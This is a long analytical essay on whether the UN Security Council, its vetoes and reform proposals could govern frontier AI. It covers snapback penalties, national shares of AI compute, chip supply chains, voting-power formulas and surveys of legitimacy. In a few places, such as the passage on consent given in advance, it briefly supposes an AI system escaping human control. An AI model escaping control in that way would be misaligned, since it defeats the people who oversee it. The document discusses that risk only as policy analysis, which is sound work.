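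Neither text covers AI as such. If an armed group planned to release an AI-designed pathogen against civilians, that would probably be a crime against humanity, and a government that had signed the code should not vote against a credible plan to stop it. A company that accidentally lost control of a model, or trained one recklessly, would not be committing any of the listed crimes, however many people died. States could write a similar code for AI, but the exception for vital interests would exclude the hardest cases, since the United States and China would both claim a vital interest in their leading AI companies.

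President Biden made a looser promise in September 2022, when he said that permanent members should use the veto only in "rare, extraordinary situations". The United States vetoed several resolutions on Gaza over the next two years. It could say that each veto met that standard, which is a weakness of any promise interpreted by the party that made it.

In its response, resolution 76/262, the General Assembly asks permanent members to explain their vetoes rather than refrain from using them. Liechtenstein proposed the resolution, Britain, France and the United States co-sponsored it, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote on 26 April 2022. Within ten working days of a veto, the Assembly's president must convene a debate on the situation, unless the Assembly is already holding an emergency session on it. The permanent member that cast the veto may speak first, and the Assembly invites the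 Council to send it a report at least 72 hours before the debate.

India had counted 20 vetoed drafts by April 2026, so the Assembly has had many chances to use the procedure. The resolution applies to vetoes on every subject, so it would cover one on AI. If China blocked an inspection of a Chinese laboratory, for example, other governments could ask it why in front of the 193-member Assembly, and independent scientists could examine its answer. But China wouldn't have to answer, and the debate can't reverse the veto.

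### Buchanan and Keohane on a blocked Council

Buchanan and Keohane, who treat accountability as an important part of legitimacy, have proposed attaching consequences to such explanations. *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004) considers military action against a grave threat that is not yet imminent. Under their proposal, a government that wanted to act would first have to present its evidence to the Security Council and agree to an impartial review afterwards. If the review found that the government had made false claims or used excessive force, the government would face penalties, such as paying compensation. Governments that had opposed the action would also have to answer for their judgement.

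If the Council still refused, the government could take its case to a coalition of democracies, under the same rules of accountability. Buchanan and Keohane hoped this alternative would also make the Council behave more responsibly. But governments outside the coalition, notably China and Russia, would have little reason to accept its authority, and a strike on a Chinese data centre could start a war no matter who had approved it.

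Reviewing a veto afterwards suits moderate AI dangers better than extreme ones. Suppose the United States vetoed an inspection of a model that later helped criminals shut down a port. A commission could establish what American officials had known, and the United States could owe compensation under terms it had accepted earlier. No compensation would be adequate for an engineered pandemic, and a worse catastrophe might leave nobody alive to conduct a review.

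In *Precommitment Regimes for Intervention* (2011), Buchanan and Keohane proposed a different way to act when the Council would not. A vulnerable democracy could authorise a group of other states in advance to intervene on its territory, for example if soldiers overthrew its elected government. Their authority would come from the country's consent, so a Council veto would not remove it.

Consent given in advance could have a less violent use with AI. A country with large data centres but few specialists could authorise its neighbours to send engineers to cut the power if an AI system there escaped control and its own government failed to respond. Lawyers would disagree about whether that consent remained valid if a later government objected. More importantly, a country can consent only for itself, and the countries with the most dangerous laboratories are the least likely to let foreigners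 shut those laboratories down.

### An AI agreement with automatic penalties

Suppose the United States and China agreed on a treaty requiring any company that trains a model above a certain size to let international inspectors test the model and check that its weights are secure. A serious breach would lead to a worldwide ban on supplying the offending country with advanced chips, the machines that make them, and foreign computing capacity.

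The Iran snapback restored sanctions that the Council had already imposed, but no country is under UN sanctions over AI. To use the same mechanism for AI, the Council would first have to adopt penalties against every country, suspend them at once, and provide for the suspension to end for any country in serious breach. That resolution would need nine votes, and any permanent member could veto it. China and Russia accepted the snapback in 2015 when the target was Iran, but with AI each permanent member would be accepting penalties that might fall on itself.

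The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, which make much of the equipment, would be bound even without their consent, but the penalties would have little effect unless these three countries enforced them. Other countries would object, as India did to resolution 1540, that the Council was legislating for states with no vote. Inviting them to join the treaty talks would partly address this objection.

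In 2015 the permanent members let any participant in the Iran nuclear deal start the snapback of UN sanctions if it believed Iran had breached the deal. An AI agreement would do better to require inspectors to find a breach first, because the United States and China distrust each other's motives. The American snapback attempt in 2020 also showed how easily the other members can dismiss a self-interested accusation.

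The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is one model. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) explains that the agency can inspect nuclear sites and report violations but has no power to punish them. Its board has 35 members, 13 of them chosen for their advanced nuclear technology, and no member has a veto. In June 2025 the board found Iran in breach of its obligations by 19 votes to 3, although China and Russia voted against. An AI inspectorate could have a similar board that made its findings by a two-thirds majority. Even Gromyko accepted majority decisions inside the control body.

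Getting the inspectors into the laboratories would be harder. Wasil and colleagues note that the United States rejected a way to verify the ban on biological weapons because it might expose commercial secrets, and that AI companies would object for the same reason. Zaidi and Dafoe also think nuclear activity is easier to detect from outside than AI development.

The thirty-day wait would also be a problem. It was tolerable in Iran's case, because the breaches had built up over years, but a company might finish a training run before the Council voted. The inspectorate would need the power to order a short pause before the vote. The draft superintelligence treaty gives the head of its technical body a similar power, to change limits for thirty days before the executive council has to approve.

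The procedure could work well against an ordinary country, such as one that let a company train a banned model in return for investment. The inspectors would report the breach, the penalties would return after thirty days, and the country would soon run short of chips. If the country was allied with China or Russia, the Iran case suggests that the penalties would legally return but that its ally would ignore them.

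Suppose the inspectors found that an American company had broken the rules with its government's help. The United States would need a resolution to keep the penalties suspended, and China could veto it. The American veto could not stop the penalties from taking effect, but the United States could still obstruct them afterwards, because it would sit on the committee that oversaw them, where any member can block a decision. The original agreement would therefore have to give the inspectors a permanent budget and mandate that the committee could not control.

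The agreement would also have to say when the penalties end. If lifting them took another resolution, China could veto it and keep them in force indefinitely, even after the American company had stopped. Either country would be unlikely to sign an agreement that exposed its own companies to this. The penalties should instead lapse when the inspectors certify that the breach is over.

But a chip embargo is a poor threat against either country, for the same reasons as an embargo recommended by the Assembly. A Council resolution would at least give the countries that supply America a legal duty they could cite, and the Charter makes that duty prevail over their other treaties, but few would risk their alliance with Washington to fulfil it.

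The stronger penalty would be to release the other side from its own limits. If the United States cheated, China could resume training without the Council's permission. This is close to what Wallace expected to happen under an atomic treaty. The threat would deter a government that feared its rival's next model, but carrying it out would restart the race that the treaty was meant to stop. The treaty could reduce that danger by letting the injured side match the breach but not exceed it, and only for as long as inspectors found that the breach continued.

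## Are the permanent members the leading AI powers?

The practical defence of the veto is that rules on AI will fail without the support of the states that could wreck them. The United States and China are such states. Britain, France and Russia also hold a veto, but together they have only a small part of the world's AI computing power. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea have no veto, yet they make products that the leading AI developers depend on.

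### Computing power, models and data centres

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, published the latest estimate of national shares of AI computing power on 27 October 2026. It traced AI chips using customs records and China's own chip production. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 per cent of the computing power supplied since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. The American share is growing, from between 60 and 63 per cent in each year from 2022 to 2024 to 78 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that relays the same data.

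Figures for the other three permanent members are rougher. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank's slide deck, puts the European Union's share of the most advanced computing power at less than 5 per cent, and the combined share of all countries outside the EU, the United States and China at 5 per cent. The first figure includes France, and the second includes Britain and Russia along with Japan, India, the Gulf states and every other country.

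| Permanent member | Share of AI compute | Notable language models, 2025 | Large AI data centres |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 72% | 104 | The three largest that Epoch tracks |
| China | About 10% | 62 | Huawei's Horinger site, with 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee |
| France | Within the EU's share of under 5% | Within Europe's 6 | A 1,000-megawatt campus planned for 2028 |
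| United Kingdom | Within the remaining 5% | 2 | None among the three largest |
| Russia | Within the remaining 5% | No separate figure | None among the three largest |

The model counts also come from MUFG, which ranks South Korea third in the world with nine models. Counting gives a minor release the same weight as a world-leading model, so it probably understates the gap. A chart by Dror Poleg, updated in August 2026, adds up the computing power used to train the models in Epoch's database, and the United States and China account for nearly all of it. Russia appears in Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026), but the threshold for a "large-scale" model is 10²³ operations, which can cost as little as hundreds of thousands of dollars.

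Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), updated on 6 November, puts New Carlisle, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, first. Its capacity is about 1,037 megawatts, more than the city of San Diego draws on average. Colossus 2 has 946 megawatts and OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, has 824. All three are in the United States, as are the five largest sites under construction or expansion.

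### What the estimates leave out

Epoch estimates a site's power from satellite images of its cooling equipment, permits and company statements. It expects about four in five estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. New Carlisle could therefore easily have anywhere from 740 to 1,450 megawatts, and the order of the top three is uncertain. Epoch's dataset also covered only 26 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity in March 2026, according to the method note to its *Largest AI Data Center*, though Epoch looked hardest for the biggest sites.

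China's total is the least certain. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures in Epoch's data on computing clusters as lower bounds because China discloses so little. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty: Epoch estimates that chips with the combined computing power of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100s had reached China illegally by the end of 2025.

Chinese companies also rent computing power abroad. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented machines make up about a fifth of China's supply, and a third of what it can use to train its most advanced models. If Epoch's 10 per cent covers only machines inside China, adding the rented ones would bring it to 12 or 13 per cent. Epoch's shares imply that the United States has about seven times China's computing power, but the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that it has about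 sixteen times as much for training, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026).

None of this is likely to put Britain, France or Russia in the same class. A secret Russian data centre to rival Colossus 2 would need a power supply visible from space and hundreds of thousands of chips that Russia cannot lawfully buy.

The rented machines do increase the number of states whose cooperation matters. Epoch tracks overseas sites with links to Chinese tenants, and ChinaTalk calculates that three sites in Johor, Malaysia, have 94 per cent of the capacity. If a Chinese company were training a dangerous model there, Beijing could order the company to stop, Washington could refuse the site more chips, and Malaysia, which has no veto, could cut the power.

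The United States has already begun to use its part of that control. Under a rule it issued on 16 November 2026, suppliers need an American licence to send chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more computing power than about 760 H100 chips provide. American law also applies to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, which run data centres on several continents and, by Epoch AI's estimate, held 71 per cent of all AI computing power at the end of 2025.

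### Who could cut off the chips

Advanced AI chips are usually designed by American firms. MacroPolo's *AI Chips Supply Chain Map* puts the American share of the market for chip designs and design software at 85 per cent and China's at 5 per cent. Many of the ordinary processors used alongside AI chips are based on designs from the British firm Arm, but a developer could use other processors instead.

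A factory then prints the design onto silicon with extreme ultraviolet light. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that do this. They depend on mirrors from Zeiss and lasers from Trumpf, two German firms in Globaia's map of the supply chain. In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to sell one to a Chinese customer, but after American pressure it did not renew the licence, and ASML never delivered the machine.

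TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). It also does most of the advanced packaging, which joins the processor to its memory. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make most of this memory, which is stacked to supply data quickly, and the American firm Micron is the other main supplier. Japan supplies specialised chemicals and tools for several of these stages. China is short of these components, and Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 per cent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory.

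These places could slow AI development at different speeds. If the Netherlands stopped selling chip-making machines, existing factories would go on making chips, and the effect would build up over years as new factories failed to open. If Taiwan or South Korea stopped deliveries, developers would run short of new chips within months. Neither step would halt a training run on chips already installed, because only the owner or the host government could switch those chips off. These places are therefore very important to a lasting limit on AI but could contribute little to an emergency stop.

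The United States shares their control, because its export rules cover many foreign products made with American technology. After the November rule, TSMC and Samsung began to pause shipments to the Chinese companies ByteDance and Baidu, according to a Financial Times report that ChinaTalk relays. If the United States cooperates, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan may therefore cooperate too. Their cooperation would be much harder to get if the United States were the state breaking the rules.

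Taiwan is a special problem for the UN because the People's Republic has held China's seat since 1971. Taiwan therefore has no vote in the Assembly, cannot stand for election to the Council and may not address the Council's open debates. Council decisions bind member states, which Taiwan is not, and China could veto any text that treated Taiwan as a separate party. Taiwan might cooperate anyway, as it did in 2017 when it banned trade with North Korea to match the Council's sanctions. A separate AI agreement could also admit Taiwan under another name. Taiwan joined the World Trade Organization in 2002 as a "separate customs territory", a month after China.

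### Three lists that barely overlap

| State or place | Veto? | Home of leading developers? | Control over a necessary input |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | Yes | Yes | Chip design, design software, some memory |
| China | Yes | Yes | Rare earths and some other raw materials |
| United Kingdom | Yes | Only through Google DeepMind | None that developers could not replace |
| France | Yes | No, though Mistral is well known | None |
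| Russia | Yes | No | None |
| Taiwan | No, and no UN seat | No | Manufacture and packaging |
| Netherlands | No | No | Lithography machines |
| South Korea | No | No, but several smaller ones | Memory |
| Japan | No | No | Chemicals and tools |
| Germany | No | No | Mirrors and lasers for lithography |

Britain is the hardest permanent member to classify. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so a British law could restrict some of the world's best AI researchers. But its American owner could move the work to the United States.

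On AI capability alone, three of the five permanent members, Britain, France and Russia, have no good claim to a veto. The theory that great powers earn their privileges by managing shared dangers does not help much, because these three could not manage the danger from AI. Scher and colleagues' proposal is closer to the actual distribution of power. They propose an executive council of two, which they expect may later include states with "specific leverage" over AI development. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea would presumably qualify before Russia.

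The three weaker members have little AI industry to protect, so they should be more impartial about rules for AI companies. But Russia's record on other technologies suggests that it would find other reasons to use its veto, and even a small industry can influence a government. In 2023, when the French AI company Mistral was a few months old, France joined Germany and Italy in pressing for lighter EU rules on general-purpose models.

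### Claims from capability and claims from exposure

Two of the G4 candidates for permanent seats, Japan and Germany, supply inputs that the world's chip factories need, though Epoch AI describes their role in AI computing as marginal. India's case rests more on the future. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, credits it with at least five centres for advanced AI computing, and the Indian company Reliance plans a 1,000-megawatt one in Gujarat. Brazil also has plans, but South America has almost no such centres today. South Korea opposes new permanent seats, but it has a better claim to one than any of the four, since it controls most of the memory chip supply and has more notable AI models than any country except the two leaders.

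Capability is also a poor basis for a permanent seat. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* expects countries outside the United States, China and Europe to hold around 11 per cent of AI computing power by 2031, compared with 5 per cent for Europe. Much of the growth would come from the Gulf. The United Arab Emirates is planning a 5,000-megawatt campus, about five times the size of New Carlisle, although American companies will help to run it. Nobody has proposed a permanent seat for the Emirates, and the ranking might have changed again by the time a Charter amendment creating one could take effect under Article 108.

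African states have almost no capability of this kind. The ITU, citing researchers at Oxford, says only 32 countries host advanced AI computing and more than 150 have none. Iluobe and Selvan describe Africa as largely a consumer of frontier AI, with limited capacity to regulate it. Africa's claim therefore has to rest on its exposure to the risks. An engineered pathogen would spread in Lagos whether or not Nigeria had a data centre, and would probably kill more people where hospitals are short of beds and oxygen. Dependence is a slower form of exposure. Boxi Wu, one of the Oxford researchers, warned in TIME that poorer countries may come to rely on AI systems from richer ones "without having a say in how they work".

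The two sorts of claim support different powers. A state that makes an essential input can argue for a veto on the practical ground that the rule would fail without its cooperation. A state that can only suffer the harm has no such leverage. It needs rules to be adopted, and a veto can only block them, so a veto helps it only when the danger is an unfair rule. Exposure is also too widespread to justify singling out particular countries. It gives Africa a strong claim to more votes, but it is no basis for choosing which two African governments should hold them permanently, and small island states could make the same argument.

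### When anyone can download the model

All these lists are based on the assumption that danger comes from the few places able to train the largest models. Open-weight models weaken that assumption because anyone can copy the published weights, run the model on their own machines and train it further, including to remove its refusals. According to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, most of the leading Chinese companies publish their best models, which score about as well as American ones did six and a half months earlier.

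If that continues, a capability that an American company keeps behind safeguards could be free to download in just over six months. One government could prevent this before release by ordering its company not to publish the model. After release, no government can recall the copies, and preventing misuse depends on police, customs officers and DNA suppliers in every country where someone might run it. China's consent therefore matters far more than its 10% share of the world's computing power suggests.

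Falling costs have a similar effect. If better methods divide the cost of training a model of a given ability by r each year, a model that costs C today will cost C / rᵗ after t years. In an invented example where a dangerous model costs $1 billion today and r is 3, the same ability would cost about $12 million after four years, which a university or a small ministry could afford. After six years it would cost about $1.4 million, which a criminal group could afford.

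Running such a model may also be cheap. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an open American model, matches xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly ninety times fewer weights. It fits on a single high-end chip. Matching scores on a few tests do not make the two models equally useful for building a weapon, but they show why the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would set its limit as low as 16 H100s' worth of chips in one place outside a monitored facility. That is about a millionth of the 17.1 million H100 equivalents that Stanford HAI counts worldwide, and almost any country could host a cluster that broke this limit.

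This trend has limits. Cheap models are usually older, and by the time a criminal group has one, hospitals and governments may have better models to defend themselves with. Running thousands of copies at once still takes a large data centre. The most powerful systems, which are the most likely to escape human control, will probably still come from a few companies in the United States and China.

Which states must cooperate therefore depends on the danger. Limiting the largest training runs requires only the two leading AI powers, the countries that make the chips and those that host big data centres. Preventing the misuse of models that anyone can download may eventually require every country with competent biologists and internet access. If each of those countries had a veto, there would be no rule at all. A duty binding every state, like the one in resolution 1540, would be most useful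 against misuse by terrorists, but Britain, France and Russia could each veto it.

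## Would a larger Council be more accepted, and could it still act?

The main practical argument for enlarging the Security Council is that a duty binding on every country is easier to enforce if governments accept the body that imposed it. The main practical argument against is that a larger Council would agree on less. Most research on reform starts from one of these two ideas, according to *A Review of the Academic Debate about United Nations Security Council Reform* (Winther, 2020). Scholars have gradually moved towards changing how the Council works, while governments still mostly call for new seats. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), a Washington think tank, was unsure whether any plausible enlargement would make the Council function better, but expected its performance and legitimacy to suffer if nothing changed.

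### Counting the votes

In 1971 the sociologist James Coleman proposed measuring how easily a voting body can act by the share of all possible combinations of yes and no votes that would pass a resolution. The Council's fifteen members can vote in 2¹⁵, or 32,768, ways. To pass, a resolution needs yes votes from all five permanent members and at least four of the ten elected ones. The elected members can vote in 1,024 ways, and in 176 of these fewer than four vote yes. That leaves 848 winning combinations, or 2.59 per cent of the total.

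Suppose the Council grows to 25 seats and needs 15 votes to pass a resolution. With the current five vetoes, at least ten of the other 20 members must also agree, and the share of possible yes-or-no vote combinations that pass falls by less than a third, to 1.84 per cent. If six of the new members also get vetoes, the share falls to 0.047 per cent, about 39 times smaller than with five vetoes.

The 15-vote threshold in that example is an assumption. The table uses each plan's own threshold if it has one, and otherwise applies today's ratio and rounds up.

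| Council | Seats | Vetoes | Votes needed | Combinations that pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Today | 15 | 5 | 9 | 2.59% |
| G4, before the 15-year review | 25 | 5 | 14 | 2.34% |
| G4, if the review grants vetoes | 25 | 11 | 14 | 0.049% |
| African Model | 26 | 11 | 16 | 0.046% |
| L.69 | 27 | 11 | 15 | 0.048% |
| Uniting for Consensus | 27 | 5 | 17 | 1.30% |
| Fixed regional seats, six of them | 22 | 11 | 14 | 0.047% |

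The plans with eleven vetoes score almost the same because the voting threshold hardly affects their scores. If v members have a veto, at most one in 2ᵛ combinations of votes can pass a resolution, even if it needs no other votes. That ceiling is 3.1 per cent for five vetoes and 0.049 per cent for eleven. The threshold matters much more with five vetoes. Pakistan has suggested requiring 17 or 18 votes in a Council of 26. If all the new members were elected, a threshold of 17 would give 1.04 per cent and a threshold of 18 would give 0.60 per cent.

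Coleman's index assumes that every government is as likely to vote no as yes, so any body with vetoes seems almost unable to act. A less severe assumption is that each veto-holder objects to one draft in ten, independently of the others. With two veto-holders, as in an executive council of the United States and China, 81 per cent of drafts would then meet no objection. The figure falls to 59 per cent with five veto-holders and 31 per cent with eleven.

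Governments' objections are not independent. China and Russia often object to the same draft, and a text that every government finds harmless will pass however many have a veto. If every government objected to the same drafts, 90 per cent would pass with five veto-holders or with eleven. If no two governments objected to the same draft, 50 per cent would pass with five and possibly none with eleven. Sponsors also rewrite or withdraw texts before a vote, so the drafts that reach a vote are less likely to be vetoed than either calculation assumes.

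The two figures therefore show how much harder a reform could make it to pass resolutions if the new veto-holders objected to different things from the old ones. They don't forecast how often an AI resolution would pass. Veto-holders are more likely to differ in this way over a limit on computing power than over a duty to outlaw AI-designed pathogens.

### Gould and Rablen on fairness and speed

*Reform of the United Nations Security Council* (Gould and Rablen, 2017) compares how reforms would affect the Council's ability to act and its fairness. It examines eight rule changes taken from eleven proposals, and then the effect of adding elected seats.

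Their standard of fairness starts from a person who does not know which country they will live in. Such a person would want every citizen to have the same chance of influencing the Council, taking into account how often each country sits on it as well as what its vote can do there. The condition they derive is that

p × b / √q

should be the same for every country, where p is the share of years that the country spends on the Council, b is its voting power while there, and q is its population. The square root appears because one voter's chance of deciding a national ballot shrinks with the square root of the number of voters. On this standard India should have about 370 times as much expected voting power as Tuvalu. It would have 140,000 times as much if power were proportional to population, and the same amount if every state counted equally.

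They estimated p by simulating 100,000 years of elections in which a country's chances depended on its population, its income per head and how long ago it last served. They also measured whether regions had fair shares. Gould and Rablen (2016) had earlier found that Africa was the most underrepresented region and that Eastern Europe had more than twice its fair share.

Requiring two permanent members to vote no before a veto takes effect was the only one of the eight changes that improved both fairness and the ability to act. It raised the chance of approval from 1 per cent to 2.21 per cent. Turning six elected seats into permanent ones with vetoes lowered that chance to 0.2 per cent and made the Council less fair overall. Regions gained, but power became more concentrated in a few countries. Permanent seats without a veto, which the G4 offered to accept for the first fifteen years, also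 concentrated power but left the chance of approval unchanged in a Council of fifteen.

These percentages differ from Coleman's because Gould and Rablen allow abstentions. They say a country would abstain one time in six, but a direct calculation on those odds gives a chance of approval of about 2.3 per cent for today's Council and 0.19 per cent with eleven vetoes. The published 1 per cent for today's Council assumes that support, opposition and abstention are equally likely. On the stated odds, the six extra vetoes would divide the chance of approval by about twelve, instead of the five reported.

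Adding elected seats made the Council fairer but slower. Each further seat brought a smaller gain in fairness and a larger loss in the ability to act, provided the Council still needed 60 per cent of its members to agree. Gould and Rablen also assessed whole reform packages, and the African Union's 2005 plan was the fairest of those that no other package beat on both fairness and the ability to act. Its five extra elected seats diluted the power of its eleven permanent members, so the same vetoes looked much less unfair in a Council of 26 than in one of fifteen.

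Under the two-veto rule, seven of the ten drafts on weapons and climate discussed earlier would have passed on the same votes, because Russia alone vetoed them. But China abstained on several of the seven and might have voted no if Russia had needed its help. On AI, China could often count on Russia for a second veto, while the United States would have to persuade Britain or France, neither of which still uses its veto. The United States would therefore lose more than China from the change, and it can block the amendment.

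Gould and Rablen also describe the smallest possible weakening of the veto, which would let the Council override a permanent member if all fourteen others voted in favour. This change would have altered none of those ten results, since no draft received more than thirteen votes.

### What governments say about the Council

Whether governments would accept a larger Council depends on their beliefs, which voting formulas don't measure. Binder and Heupel (2015), in *The Legitimacy of the UN Security Council*, looked for evidence of these beliefs in the General Assembly's debates on the Council's annual reports. They read every third debate from 1991 to 2009, seven in all, and recorded each passage in which a government praised or criticised the Council. If a speaker repeated a complaint within one debate, they counted it only once. They found 1,531 judgements from 117 states.

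Of these, 73 per cent were negative. About two-thirds of the criticism concerned procedure, a quarter concerned the Council's performance, and a tenth concerned whether it had exceeded its legal powers. Binder and Heupel concluded that the Council had a serious legitimacy deficit but still had "some rudimentary degree of legitimacy".

New seats would answer only part of the procedural criticism. Of all the negative judgements, 19 per cent were about who takes part in decisions and 10 per cent were about great-power dominance. Another 36 per cent were about secrecy or a lack of accountability, and the Council could do something about both without amending the Charter. Governments already gave it some credit for its efforts on transparency, which was also the subject they praised most.

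States serving on the Council were less critical of it than other states were. Binder and Heupel suggest that serving, even for two years, creates some loyalty. If so, the Uniting for Consensus plan would spread that loyalty faster. A Council with 22 elected members serving two-year terms could admit eleven states a year, compared with five now. But the serving states in this comparison include the permanent members, who have obvious reasons to approve of the Council, and states that already like it may try harder to win a seat.

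The debates took place long before the Council discussed AI, so they show only which general complaints an AI resolution would probably meet. Only 3 per cent of the criticism was that the Council interpreted "threat to the peace" too broadly, which suggests that a finding about AI under Article 39 would not by itself offend most governments. However, non-democracies worried more about overreach than democracies did, whereas the strongest opponent of global AI rules today is the United States.

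Governments also use Assembly speeches for diplomacy. One may attack the Council's secrecy to please an ally, or stay silent because it is content. On average, only 43 states spoke in each debate. Public complaints are better evidence of which arguments governments expect others to respect than of how they would respond to a resolution that burdened them.

### What the public would accept

Citizens have had less chance to comment. In 2019 Farsan Ghassim, Mathias Koenig-Archibugi and Luis Cabrera surveyed 7,610 people in Argentina, China, India, Russia, Spain and the United States, and they published the results in 2022 in *Public opinion on institutional designs for the United Nations*. They asked people to choose between hypothetical versions of the UN that differed in nine respects, including who had a veto and whether decisions were binding. By varying the features together, the researchers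 could estimate how much each one attracted or repelled people.

*Global citizens want a stronger and more democratic United Nations*, published in Good Authority, describes a survey in which the least popular feature in every country was a UN whose decisions bind only the states that accept them. Respondents preferred binding decisions on peace and security and on important economic and environmental matters. This is some evidence that the public would support a body that could make AI rules, though the American government's position is close to the option that Americans in the survey liked least.

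Respondents in China, Russia and the United States tended to support their own country's veto, while those in the other three countries disliked the present arrangement. Yet respondents did not, on average, want to abolish vetoes, and both groups favoured giving them to more major countries. That popular change would make it harder for the Council to act, because adding vetoes hinders agreement far more than adding seats does. Respondents do not appear to have been told this.

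Its sample also limits what it can show. None of the six countries is African, although Africa has the strongest claim to new seats. The respondents came from online panels that people choose to join, so they may differ from the rest of their country's population even though they were matched to it by age, gender and region. Preferences also depended partly on whether the respondent's own country would gain or lose influence.

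*Perceptions of a Global Democratic Deficit* (Ghassim, 2024) also reports that different scholars have consistently found substantial public support for making international organisations more democratic and extending their powers. Ghassim presents a later study in *New Oxford/Dublin research*, on the website of a group that campaigns for world federalism. It reports majorities for much stronger and more democratic global governance. These surveys concern global institutions in general, and people who support a stronger UN may not support having a foreign inspector in a local data centre.

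### Hurd's doubt about new members

In a 2008 article, *Myths of Membership*, the political scientist Ian Hurd questioned whether new members would make the Council more legitimate. Winther cites him as noting that scholars of international relations had paid little attention to how legitimacy works or what it means. The claim that new members would add legitimacy is a prediction about how nearly 200 governments will react, though reformers often treat it as obvious.

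The record partly supports his doubt. In the debates Binder and Heupel studied, the share of positive judgements rose from 22 per cent in 1991 to 36 per cent in 2003, then fell to 19 per cent in 2006. The Council's structure stayed the same throughout, so something other than the number and type of seats must have caused those swings. The enlargement of 1965 also didn't settle the matter for long. By 1979 India and other states were asking the Assembly to consider another.

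A new seat may also please the country that gets it but annoy the neighbours it is supposed to represent, as Pakistan's opposition to India's bid suggests. In *Rising Powers, UN Security Council Reform, and the Failure of Rhetorical Coercion*, Binder and Heupel found that the G4's arguments for its bids in 2005 persuaded neither the permanent members nor the wider membership. If other governments did not believe that these four would make the Council more legitimate, giving them seats might not have done so.

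The Council's influence may never have depended on fair membership. The political scientist Erik Voeten describes the Council as an "elite pact" that helps governments coordinate on which uses of power to resist. On that view, a Council vote on AI would matter because governments could use it to judge what others were likely to do, and the signal would be clearest if it came from the most powerful states. Binder and Heupel object that many governments do not accept this role, and cite those governments' complaints about great-power dominance.

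Hurd argued in *After Anarchy* (2007) that states defer to an international organisation when they perceive it as legitimate. Diplomatic Courier's *The UN Legitimacy Series Part IV* reports him telling a panel that an unrepresentative Council can lose legitimacy. This is compatible with his doubt about new members, because a government that resents exclusion may not be satisfied when another country from its region gets a seat. Chesterman suspects that the deeper problem is a mismatch between what people expect of the Council and what its member states will deliver, rather than its structure or procedure. Adding seats would not by itself make the United States more willing to regulate its AI companies.

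### Would excluded states carry out the rules?

The reply to Hurd is that the Council needs help from the states it excludes. It has no police force or customs service of its own. In a follow-up to their 2015 study, Binder and Heupel point out that the Council depends on member states to monitor compliance, supply peacekeepers and enforce sanctions. A state that had no part in a decision has less reason to spend money carrying it out, and Maggi and Morelli give the same warning in their model of outvoted members.

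A dissatisfied region can resist the Council's decisions, as African states did over the UN sanctions on Libya, the subject of another article by Hurd. In March 1992 the Council banned flights to and from Libya to make it hand over two suspects in the bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland. In June 1998 the Organisation of African Unity, the African Union's predecessor, announced that its members would stop observing the ban that September unless Britain and the United States agreed to a trial in a neutral country. The two governments agreed in August.

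That partly supports the reply, but three African states were on the Council in 1992, and all three abstained. They did not consider the sanctions fair despite having seats, so representation alone did not secure African compliance. An African veto might have forced a compromise six years earlier or prevented any sanctions at all.

Resolution 1540 suggests that states may cooperate even without a seat on the Council. More than 180 have sent the resolution's committee at least one report on their controls over weapons of mass destruction, although most had no vote on it. Inspecting laboratories and policing borders cost far more than reporting, and some governments lack the staff for this work. A seat on the Council would not give a poor country more inspectors, so a rule on AI-built pathogens might depend more on money and training than on changing the membership.

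*Optimal voting rules for international organizations* argues formally that unequal membership can help to sustain cooperation. It models an organisation that has to give its members a reason to carry out each decision. For some values of the model's parameters, the best arrangement has as many permanent members with vetoes, and as many temporary members without them, as the present Council. This result challenges the assumption that equal votes always produce better compliance, but it holds only under certain conditions, and nobody has shown that AI meets them.

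### Which AI measures need everyone

How much this matters depends on who must comply with a measure. A cap on the largest training runs would depend on perhaps eight places: the United States, China, the five others that supply essential parts of the chip industry, and Malaysia, which hosts large data centres. If each had a 99 per cent chance of keeping to the cap, independently of the others, the chance that all eight would do so is 92 per cent. If all 193 UN members had to comply, the chance would be 14 per cent.

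Wider representation would do little to improve compliance with such a cap. The proposed reforms would not give Taiwan a seat, and only the G4's plan is designed to give Japan and Germany permanent seats. New members from Africa could make the cap fairer, but its success would not depend on their cooperation.

Testing the most capable models before release also depends mainly on the few countries where companies build them. A chip embargo needs cooperation from somewhat more countries, because smugglers can route shipments through places that neither make nor use many chips. A record of AI incidents becomes more useful with each country that reports, but it is still useful if one refuses.

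Rules against the misuse of downloadable models need the widest compliance, because a person planning to make a pathogen can look for the country with the laxest DNA suppliers. The case for representation is strongest here, since the Council would be asking for laws, inspectors and prosecutions from states that gain no AI industry in return. The rules would still be worth having without universal compliance, because each country that enforces them leaves such a person fewer places to buy DNA.

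An alternative to permanent enlargement is to choose participants according to the problem. *Variable Multipolarity and U.N. Security Council Reform* (2012) argues that changing crises require different combinations of states, and that reform should include the relevant states in each decision instead of adding permanent members. The Charter already allows this in limited cases. Article 31 lets the Council invite a state whose interests are specially affected to join a discussion without a vote. If the Council wants troops from a state, Article 44 gives that state the right to take part in decisions about how to use them.

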